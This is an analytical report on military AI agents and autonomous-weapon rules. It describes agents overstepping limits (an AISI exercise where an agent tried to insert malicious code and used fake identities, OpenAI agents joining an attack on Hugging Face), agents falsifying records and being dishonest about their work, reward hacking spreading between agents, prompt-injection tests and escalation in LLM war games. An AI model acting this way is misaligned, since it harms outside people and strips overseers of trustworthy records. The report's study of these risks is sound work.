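The test probably overstates the danger to a well-defended system. The Gemini models ran without their usual outside defences, and the planted actions were mostly harmless, so the models had less reason to refuse them. The attacking agents also got feedback on every try, which an enemy would have to obtain by copying or probing the system. An enemy could rehearse its attacks much more easily if an army used a model anyone can download, and all three such models in the test failed in 99 scenarios out of 100.

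Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on training a model to resist hidden instructions. The surrounding software can limit what a hijacked agent can do. If an agent that reads captured messages has no tool for sending orders, an instruction hidden in those messages cannot make it send one. The instruction could still distort the summary an officer reads.

### Agents that exceed their task

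Agents can also go beyond their instructions with no enemy involved. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

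The agent was trying to complete the exercise. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and not told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete as intended. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also appeared in runs where the agent had what it needed. AISI cautions that it can't yet tell how far the agent treated the events as real.

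OpenAI had a larger incident the same month. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 test agents used an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified records, all on a small scale. Such falsification is a serious problem for Sahoo's framework, which relies on agents' logs to reconstruct what went wrong after an incident, so armies would need records that the agent cannot write to.

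METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents at four large developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

Impossible tasks are common in war. An agent may be told to confirm a missile launcher's position by 06:00, but cloud may cover the site all night. The agent should report that it cannot confirm the position, but the incidents suggest that some agents would look for another way, such as redirecting another unit's drone.

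Developers have tried to train this behaviour out. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test built after the Hugging Face incident, in which the previous model went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model took unsanctioned actions more often than its predecessors in a different set of tests, which were fully simulated and run with cyber safeguards off. The model ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2 per cent of AISI's simulations (Constantin, 2026).

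Both results can be correct. An agent may keep within its limits in situations that resemble its developers' tests and exceed them elsewhere, just as a vehicle detector can do well in one landscape and badly in another. A military buyer would therefore learn little from a rate of zero without knowing which situations were tested.

OpenAI then cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, 2026), quotes the company's head of safety systems on two problems. The model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but this had not made it easier to control. The company's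 tests did catch the problems before release.

### Military use, and the case for agents

Public evidence of armies using such agents is thin. Sahoo writes that the systems now entering military service are agents built on language models, but the works cited to support this describe agents in general research. According to press reports, Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest. These reports show a language model contributing to targeting, but not that it plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. Armies may well have agents they do not discuss, so outsiders cannot tell how often the six failures occur in military use.

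There is also a good case that agents follow intent better than older software. A drone following fixed waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction, as Sahoo notes, but it will fly to a mistyped coordinate. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. OpenAI says it also takes in corrections without losing track of the original task, which earlier models sometimes failed to do. In the company's computer-use tests, which were chosen to provoke misbehaviour, its rate of bad outcomes was 2.4 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for its predecessor.

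Hawley's account of the Patriot shooting near Karbala shows how valuable it could be for an agent to check what an officer intends. An agent between the officer and the launchers might have replied that the batteries were still in automatic mode and asked whether the officer wanted them to fire.

These are the developer's own results, from office and programming work with no enemy present. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so it is less clear why an agent did not ask a question. Still, an agent that usually catches a commander's slip could prevent more accidents than it causes, provided that its own mistakes cannot cause a weapon to fire. At Karbala, that would have meant letting the agent question the order while a separate switch it could not operate kept the launchers from firing.

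## What happens when many systems interact

A switch that an agent cannot operate limits what that agent can do, but it doesn't limit how two armies' machines respond to each other. Even if each machine has passed every test its owner set, the two can behave in a way neither owner intended when one's output is the other's input. Testing either machine alone would not reveal this behavior.

### Two booksellers and a textbook about flies

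In 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. According to Neatorama's *The $24 Million Book on Amazon* (2011), 15 used copies were on sale from $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the prices over the following days and worked out the pattern.

Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used programs that set their prices based on each other's. About once a day, profnath's program changed its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program changed its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains why each rule made sense to its owner. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin to buy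 a copy elsewhere and send it to the customer.

A test of either program alone would have found nothing wrong. If a rival charged $40, profnath's program would set a price of $39.93 and bordeebook's would set one of $50.82. Together, they multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27, in every round. Over ten rounds, bordeebook's price rose from about $2.2 million to a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

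Neither program had a built-in sanity check, as Eisen points out in a passage quoted in Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. The rise ended when somebody at profnath noticed it and cut the price to $106.23. Bordeebook's program then lowered its price to $134.97. If both sellers had left their pricing rules unchanged, the price would have passed its old peak 51 rounds later.

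### When a loop runs away

The gain of a system is the amount by which it multiplies what it receives. If two systems with gains g₁ and g₂ respond to each other in turn, a starting value x₀ becomes, after n rounds:

xₙ = x₀ × (g₁ × g₂)ⁿ

If the product of the gains is below 1, a disturbance dies away. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows until something outside the loop stops it, such as a person, a fixed ceiling or an empty warehouse. The pair was unstable even though Profnath's own gain was below 1.

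Suppose two states patrol a disputed border with drones, and each has software that sends up one drone for every drone its sensors report on the other side. With perfect sensors, the loop gain is 1, so ten drones stay ten. If both sides' sensors overcount by 10 per cent, the gain is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 per round, and ten drones become 67 after ten rounds. Neither government has decided to escalate, and each can honestly claim that it only matches what its sensors report.

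Gains can also change with the situation. Forces on alert may answer a single radar contact with several launches. A loop with a gain of 0.9 in a calm month might therefore have a gain of 1.3 in a crisis, and years of peacetime patrols would not reveal this.

One side can stop some loops by itself. If the first state's software never sends more than 20 drones, the second state's software will settle at 22, provided it only matches the number its sensors report. The first state doesn't need to see the other's code to set this ceiling. But an enemy who learns of the ceiling can send 40 drones.

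### Stopping a market and stopping a war

The best-known example of a fast loop comes from finance. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US shares lost roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes and regained most of it within the hour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, attributes the crash partly to one trader whose manual orders interacted with much larger automated trading systems. The US market regulators' joint 2010 report put more weight on a program that one fund was using to sell futures contracts that track the level of the market.

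That program aimed to sell, each minute, 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to one another. This raised the number of trades, so the fund's program sold faster. For example, if each contract it sold led to 12 trades within a minute, the fund's program would sell 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 contracts in the next minute, a loop gain above 1.

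The Chicago exchange's software then halted trading in these contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

The halt worked because every trader in those contracts had to go through the exchange. Two states at war have no such authority above them. A state that pauses alone risks letting the other side continue unopposed. Governments can use hotlines and incident channels to ask each other for a pause, but not to impose one. Nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. EFF notes that financial systems can generally recover from a cascade of failures, but that this may not be true of systems that select targets or control fire.

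The two sides also cannot test their systems together. A trading firm can test its program on years of market records, but an army cannot do the equivalent because it does not have its opponent's software. The computer scientist David Parnas raised a similar problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US plan for automated missile defence. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his argument that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first use.

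Automation may also make people in the loop react more strongly to a rival's actions. In a crisis, each government tries to judge how far the other is willing to go, and automation makes it harder to tell whether a shot was deliberate or caused by a fault. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites research suggesting that security experts may forgive an accidental shoot-down by a person more readily than one by an AI-directed system. They may want to punish the rival for delegating the decision to a machine.

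The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads to the next with little slack or time to step in. A safeguard can make things worse because it is one more part that can interact with the others, as in Hawley's account of the Patriot shooting near Karbala.

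The booksellers' runaway loop was loosely coupled. It completed about one round a day, so a person had weeks to notice. In the border example, ten one-minute rounds take ten minutes. If an officer on each side takes half an hour to approve each response, they take ten hours. The delay doesn't lower the gain, but it gives the two governments time to telephone each other. Perrow's theory sets no measurable threshold for complexity or coupling, so it is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often they will fail.

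### Language models in simulated crises

A government that asks a language model for advice in a crisis makes the model part of such a loop. Researchers have studied what might happen by having models make decisions for states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model ran eight invented nations. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), models were given the same US-China crisis as 214 human experts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses single multiple-choice questions, so it does not test interaction.

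| Study | Models | Size | Measure of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | 150 games of 14 turns | A score for each action, from −2 (de-escalation) to 60 (nuclear) |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 80 games per set-up, against 48 human teams | How often players chose each of 21 actions |
| Payne | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Steps on a 30-step ladder, from −95 (surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
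| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, from US and Chinese developers | 9,514 prompts, five answers from each model | Share of answers that threaten or use nuclear weapons |

All five models in Rivera and colleagues' study escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns. In a scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, on a scale where one nuclear action counts as much as 15 acts of military posturing. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn. Nuclear actions made up at most about 0.2 per cent of all actions for four of the models, and about 7 per cent for the fifth, a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

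Of these four studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues compares models with human experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so these models would be a poor stand-in for any particular leader.

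In Payne's study, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games and never chose any of the eight available concessions. The outcome depended heavily on which models were playing, and also on whether the game had a deadline. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing, while a game between GPT-5.2 and Claude passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. GPT-5.2's median highest step was 175 in open-ended games, well below nuclear use at 450, but 900 in games with a deadline. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 only against itself, or only without deadlines, could have concluded that it was cautious.

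Jensen and colleagues found much lower rates than Payne. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers about escalation, depending on the model, and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides, so if each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the interaction, the choice of models or the rules of the game.

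The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that five earlier models were also inconsistent when they gave advice as free text. A staff officer who asks only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite recommendation.

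### Why the games are poor forecasts

In Payne's game, the side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory wins. The rules therefore reward each player for escalating further than the other, which pushes the loop gain above 1. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars also resulted from a rule that occasionally replaces a player's action with a stronger one. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme action short of all-out nuclear war.

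In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that a game's goals drive the escalation. Their AI players avoided war in a border crisis between two nuclear states, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war broke out only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson do not claim to know which difference from Payne's game mattered.

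Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, place more of the blame on the training texts, which cover making threats and showing resolve far more fully than backing down or accepting defeat. They add that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how human leaders would act.

The behaviour also seems fairly easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) substantially reduced escalation in a game from an earlier study with two simple, non-technical interventions. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if simple changes can make a model escalate less, others may make it escalate more, as the new goal did in League and Dawson's game.

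For these reasons, the 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance of nuclear use in a real crisis with AI advisers. The objection about goals is only partly reassuring, though, because real governments also want to win disputes and face deadlines. A defence ministry should test a model with the goals and deadlines the model would have in use, and against several different opponents, because the ministry can only guess which systems the other side will use.

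### Cheating that spreads between agents

Systems on the same side can also influence each other to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They had instructions not to write code just to fool the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

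In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. In the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of agents without one.

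That comparison alone doesn't prove copying, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and a separate experiment found that seeing honest teammates fail the test also increased cheating. Vaid's experiments that changed only what agents saw provide better evidence. When a shared record went from showing no accepted cheats to showing one, cheating rose from 9 to 86 per cent for one model and from 17 to 58 per cent for another. Rejecting cheats did not fully stop the spread. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

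The most important result for armies is that agents which rarely cheated alone often cheated once they could see each other's work. Testing agents one at a time would miss this. The closest military equivalent is a group of staff agents that share a record of finished tasks. Suppose headquarters counts a strike as assessed once an agent fills in a damage report. If one agent fills in the report without checking the footage and the system accepts it, other agents that read the record may start doing the same.

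Other parts of the result may not carry over. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, all the networks used the same model, and Vaid planted the first cheat. No agent cheated on a second problem in the networks. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat. The 44 per cent figure also does not apply to drones that only exchange positions to keep formation, because they do not read each other's work or interpret what a supervisor has accepted. Such drones can still pass on corrupted data, as in Sahoo's example of a group that comes to reject genuine orders, but the mechanism is different.

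Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. Warnings worked much less well when they came late. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did so if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. In the damage-report example, headquarters could check a report against the footage before other agents see it.

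### The case that such loops will stay rare

Armies may seldom build loops like these. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that commercial AI depends on plentiful data, many chances to train and the rule of law, and that war offers much less of each. On this view, armies will use AI mainly in orderly, institutional settings, and ambitious military automation will keep disappointing its supporters. The Strategic Defense Initiative, for example, never became an operational system.

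Governments have also shown some caution. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Ships and air defences have had automatic modes for decades, and no war is publicly known to have started because two sides' automated systems triggered each other.

That record is encouraging but short, because few crises have put fast automated systems on both sides. Even 20 such crises without a runaway loop would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk in each was below 14 per cent. Institutions can also add to the danger. According to the same essay, automation will bring "unmanageable administrative complexity", and complexity is one of the two conditions that, in Perrow's account, make accidents unavoidable.

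The argument from caution is strongest for nuclear forces, where governments have worried about accidental war for decades and a head of government usually has to approve any use. It is much weaker for cheap drones on a disputed border, where a local commander might be able to switch on an automatic response. The first few exchanges would cost so little that the commander's superiors might not notice them.

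## What draft international rules require of unpredictable systems

Governments have spent about ten years in Geneva discussing rules for autonomous weapons, including the automatic modes that a local commander could switch on at a disputed border. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, and decide by consensus, so one state can block a rule that all the others want. The treaty's expert group, the GGE, had until the end of 2026 to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so its work could lead to a binding protocol, a political declaration or nothing.

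The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to the treaty's parties the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition, so they are a good guide to what delegations wanted but not to their exact words. The chair said states had agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, on the need for control and human judgement, and on measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

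The elements are not a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript of the last afternoon, Türkiye agreed to join the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations. It took "must" to refer only to duties each state already has.

### What delegates removed

The chair's draft from the previous winter, the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)'s *Rolling text* (2025), was considerably stricter than the adopted report. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21) compared the adopted report with a later draft, from June 2026, and reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that delegates had removed many of the safeguards.

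| Provision | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use when nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Prohibited | Deleted |
| Limits on types of target, duration and area | Recommended | No deletion reported |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Recommended | Deleted |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system itself | Recommended | Deleted |
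| Timely deactivation, or a self-deactivation mechanism | Recommended | No deletion reported |
| Testing, including realistic simulations | Recommended | No deletion reported, but delegates disputed "realistic" |
| Review of modified weapons | Recommended | Deleted |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | "Shall" | Deleted |
| "Predictable", "reliable", "traceable", "explainable" | Absent | Absent, after appearing in drafts from June to September |

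"No deletion reported" is weaker than "kept", because delegates may have changed the wording of a clause without removing it.

The chair removed the clause on manufacture and transfer because he could find no verb that every delegation would accept. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, but that "should" risked weakening obligations states already had. He left the subject to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Belgium warned against diluting the text any further.

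### Effects that a commander can anticipate

The ban on using a system when its effects cannot be anticipated and limited was the deleted provision that dealt most directly with unpredictability, because it concerned the outcome of a particular attack. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singled out the ban as essential because it gives practical effect to the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

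On 2 September, according to 한겨레21, Israel asked to keep only the part of the clause about limiting effects. Its delegates argued that IHL requires states to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects for its use to be lawful. They added that surprises are common in battle. The United States called the clause redundant because another provision already required states to use these weapons in line with international law. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objection and only restated existing law.

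If Austria and the United States are right that the clause added nothing to the law, deleting it removes no legal protection. Israel also has a point that the law judges commanders by what they could reasonably expect, not by what happened. But commanders need some basis for a reasonable estimate of civilian harm. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a delegate from Utrecht University pointed out the same day that the duties of precaution and proportionality presuppose some ability to foresee effects. Israel's argument is therefore a good objection to requiring certainty, which the draft did not do, but a much weaker objection to requiring a forecast.

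A state could show that it meets such a demand by writing a forecast before each attack. In the invented search for armoured vehicles, the forecast would give the expected civilian traffic, the software's error rates in similar conditions and the resulting chance of a wrong strike. The army could then compare its forecasts with what happened. If it had forecast a 1 per cent chance of a wrong strike in each of 300 independent attacks, it should expect about three wrong strikes. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of twelve or more would be less than 1 in 10,000, so that many would almost certainly mean the forecasts had been too optimistic.

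An army can collect this evidence for small, well-watched areas, but it could not run enough trials to support the forecast for a search of 100 square kilometres of busy road. Checking the result is also difficult, because an army that strikes from a distance often doesn't learn whom it hit. A new weapon has no record of past forecasts, so commanders would have to rely entirely on tests the first time they used it.

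### Limits, fixed settings and an off switch

The December draft named four ways to limit an operation so that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control its effects: the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

Evidence of the last three is fairly easy to obtain. An army can record the settings before launch and test whether the weapon obeys them, using the kind of monitor that already enforces flight limits. The number of engagements is the easiest to test. Testers can load a weapon with ten dummy munitions, set the cap at three, present ten targets and count the engagements. A weapon with a single warhead meets a cap of one by design. Delegates removed this limit even though states could prove they had respected it more easily than any other.

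A limit on the type of target is much harder to demonstrate, because the weapon has to recognise the type. A log can prove that the commander selected "armoured vehicles only", but at the accuracy assumed in the hypothetical search, about half of the objects the software flags under that setting are not armoured vehicles.

The draft also contained no figures, so a commander could give the search of 4 square kilometres a 24-hour time limit and truthfully report that the operation had one. If traffic stayed as heavy as in the earlier example, about 29,000 vehicles would pass through the square in that time. A recorded limit is therefore useful evidence only with a forecast showing that the limit is tight enough.

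The clause on mission parameters would have required states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during the attack. Engineers can show this quite well for a drone with a frozen neural network. They can compute a digital fingerprint of the software and settings before launch and compare it with one taken afterwards, and they can store the settings where the targeting software has no permission to write. A drone that explodes on its target would have to transmit the second fingerprint shortly before impact, which jamming may prevent.

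Language-model agents are a harder case. An agent can keep its written goal word for word and still change how it acts on it, as when an agent ordered to leave a farm alone schedules flights over it as "route security". The fingerprint would still match, although the mission had changed. The word "significantly" was another weak point, because a state could decide for itself which changes were significant. In its statement on 4 September, Türkiye still referred to a clause on this subject and made clear that it would read the clause as allowing autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits that a person had already authorised. If the clause was still in the draft at that point, delegates probably removed it that evening.

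The December draft recommended that people be able to shut a weapon down in time "and/or" that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a drone with a ten-minute timer and no radio link would comply, although nobody could call off its attack in the second minute.

Testers can measure how long a weapon takes to become harmless after a command, with and without jamming. About 300 trials without a failure would show that the mechanism fails less than 1 per cent of the time in those conditions, and most armies could run that many. Testers can also stage a mistake during an exercise and time how long the crew takes to order a stop. Whether a shutdown is timely depends on the weapon. Ten seconds is fast enough for a drone that circles for an hour, but too slow for one that is four seconds from its target.

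### How realistic a test has to be

The December draft recommended testing, including realistic simulations of a weapon's use in operational environments. By July, according to the ICRC, the draft referred to realistic and variable environments. The version delegates were discussing on 2 September seems to omit both "realistic" and "variable".

Australia wanted the word "realistic" restored, because realistic simulations give users justified confidence in a system. Mexico agreed, citing the systems' cognitive limits and possible algorithmic bias, and was also willing to accept the ICRC's suggestion to refer to representative conditions. Ukraine said a simulation must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom, by contrast, asked for simulations only where necessary, since a state might establish a weapon's performance by other means. Utrecht's delegate objected to removing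 the word "variable", because a state could then test in a narrow range of places unlike those where it would use the weapon.

"Representative" is probably the most useful of these words, because testers can check it. They can list the seasons, sensors, backgrounds and proportions of civilian traffic expected in an operation and compare that list with the conditions in their trials. But no list covers what an enemy will invent next, so Ukraine's standard cannot be met if taken literally. A state can show only that its tests matched the conditions it expected.

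A smaller change may matter as much. The December version required states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". The chair later decided that nobody can ensure understanding, and changed the requirement to ensuring that these things can be understood. He described the adopted report in the same terms. The change is logical, but it shifts the requirement from what the crew understands to what the documents explain. Suppose a manual correctly states that the software mistakes combine harvesters for tanks in low sun. A unit that has the manual but has not opened it would fail the December version and could pass the new one.

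### The order of "judgement" and "control"

The drafts required context-appropriate human judgement and control. Pakistan had explained the two terms in September 2025, according to 한겨레21. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. A reviewer with an outdated database has control but little basis for judgement, while an operator who sees a bus beside the target after the link has failed can no longer act on what they see.

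In the last week, delegates argued over whether to write "control and human judgement" instead. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who opposed the new order, because "human" would then apply only to judgement, leaving room for control without human involvement. The chair's presentation of the adopted report and Türkiye's statement both use the new order. The United States had argued in 2025 that IHL does not itself require human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United Kingdom conceded the point but replied that people cannot comply with IHL unless they can make informed judgements about these weapons and control their effects.

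The difference would matter if a state claimed that a geofence alone provided the required control. Under the old wording, the state would also have to identify a person who set the boundary and could answer for it. Under the new wording, it could argue that the software was enough, although someone would still have to exercise judgement.

### Four disputed words

The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" appeared only briefly in the drafts. They were absent in December and present by June, and much of the debate on 2 September was about them.

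Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as a basis for human control and accountability. Peru wanted to keep the requirements of predictability and reliability and to mention explainability and traceability. Ukraine, whose forces use autonomous guidance at the front, defended predictability and reliability as common sense, arguing that any responsible commander wants a weapon with both. Its support is some evidence that such terms also appeal to states that expect to fight.

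Other delegations accepted the idea but wanted a qualifier. Australia proposed that a system be "adequately" predictable and explainable, enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law. Singapore backed "adequately" or "sufficiently", noting that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. The United Kingdom asked for "sufficiently" before "predictable" and wanted to drop "traceable", which engineers use to mean that someone can reconstruct how a system reached an output, not that someone can trace an attack to an accountable person.

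Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear, 한겨레21 reports. The next day, the University of Nottingham's delegate offered definitions. Traceability would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Predictability would mean reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability would mean understanding them. Türkiye answered that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that everyone agreed absolute predictability was unattainable and nobody was asking for it, but that a system still had to be predictable.

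On 3 September, the chair kept the four disputed terms and added an explanation of what they required, but all four had been removed by the time the group adopted its report.

It was fair to ask what standard was meant, because "sufficiently predictable" sets none until someone specifies what the prediction must be sufficient for. Australia's version came closest to an answer because it tied the standard to a decision that a person has to make. A commander choosing whether to attack a road with 50 civilian vehicles on it needs a much better forecast than the captain of a ship facing missiles over open sea, and Australia's wording would allow for that difference. It sets no error rate, but neither do the legal rules on proportionality, which armies apply routinely.

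Nottingham's definition had a different gap. It concerned a system's outputs, behaviour and performance, so a weapon with a stable error rate might satisfy it even if nobody could say whom the weapon would strike. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate would have closed that gap. Delegates deleted both the definition and the ban, so any requirement that a system's behaviour or effects be predictable must be inferred from general law and the remaining references to anticipated effects.

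Utrecht's delegate had foreseen that the four terms might be dropped and suggested covering their substance elsewhere in the text. Testing and measures against bias could cover reliability, and the clause on understanding could cover explainability. For predictability, the delegate pointed mainly to the ban on unanticipated effects, which was then dropped too. The rest of the text covered traceability least, so the delegate proposed a sentence saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how a weapon had functioned.

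That proposal avoided the argument over definitions, and states could comply with it at modest cost. A drone can transmit its position, the image it matched and the time of each command until impact. With such a record, investigators at Minab could have quickly learned what the software recommended and what the reviewers saw. Moon Ah-young of the South Korean peace group Peacemomo, who watched the session, told the magazine that losing the four terms weakens the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

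### Which systems the elements cover

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by a human operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this definition leaves the scope unsettled.

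Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which covered only parts the weapon needed to work. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the station was not part of the weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together much more loosely. In a network, one drone may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. Different machines may take these roles an hour later, so nobody could say in advance which combination was the weapon.

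The word "capable" widens the scope further. Sari argues that, read literally, it could include sensors and software merely because they might contribute to an autonomous attack, and states might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. The chair put on record that capability governs the whole characterization and that a system's purpose or primary function is irrelevant. A Patriot battery with an automatic mode would therefore seem to be covered even while its crew approves every shot.

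Decision-support systems are hard to classify under this scheme. If software can only send a proposed target to a person's screen, that person intervenes, and the combination of software and weapon appears to fall outside the characterization. Paragraph 25 sets no minimum for how long the person looks or what evidence they see, so 96 seconds with an old database counts as much as an hour with fresh footage. The December draft's measures against automation bias would not have applied to such software. But if the same software is connected to launchers and an officer can switch off the approval step, the combination can arguably attack by itself, which would bring it within scope even with the same screen and reviewer. Its status is less clear still if removing the approval step takes a software update.

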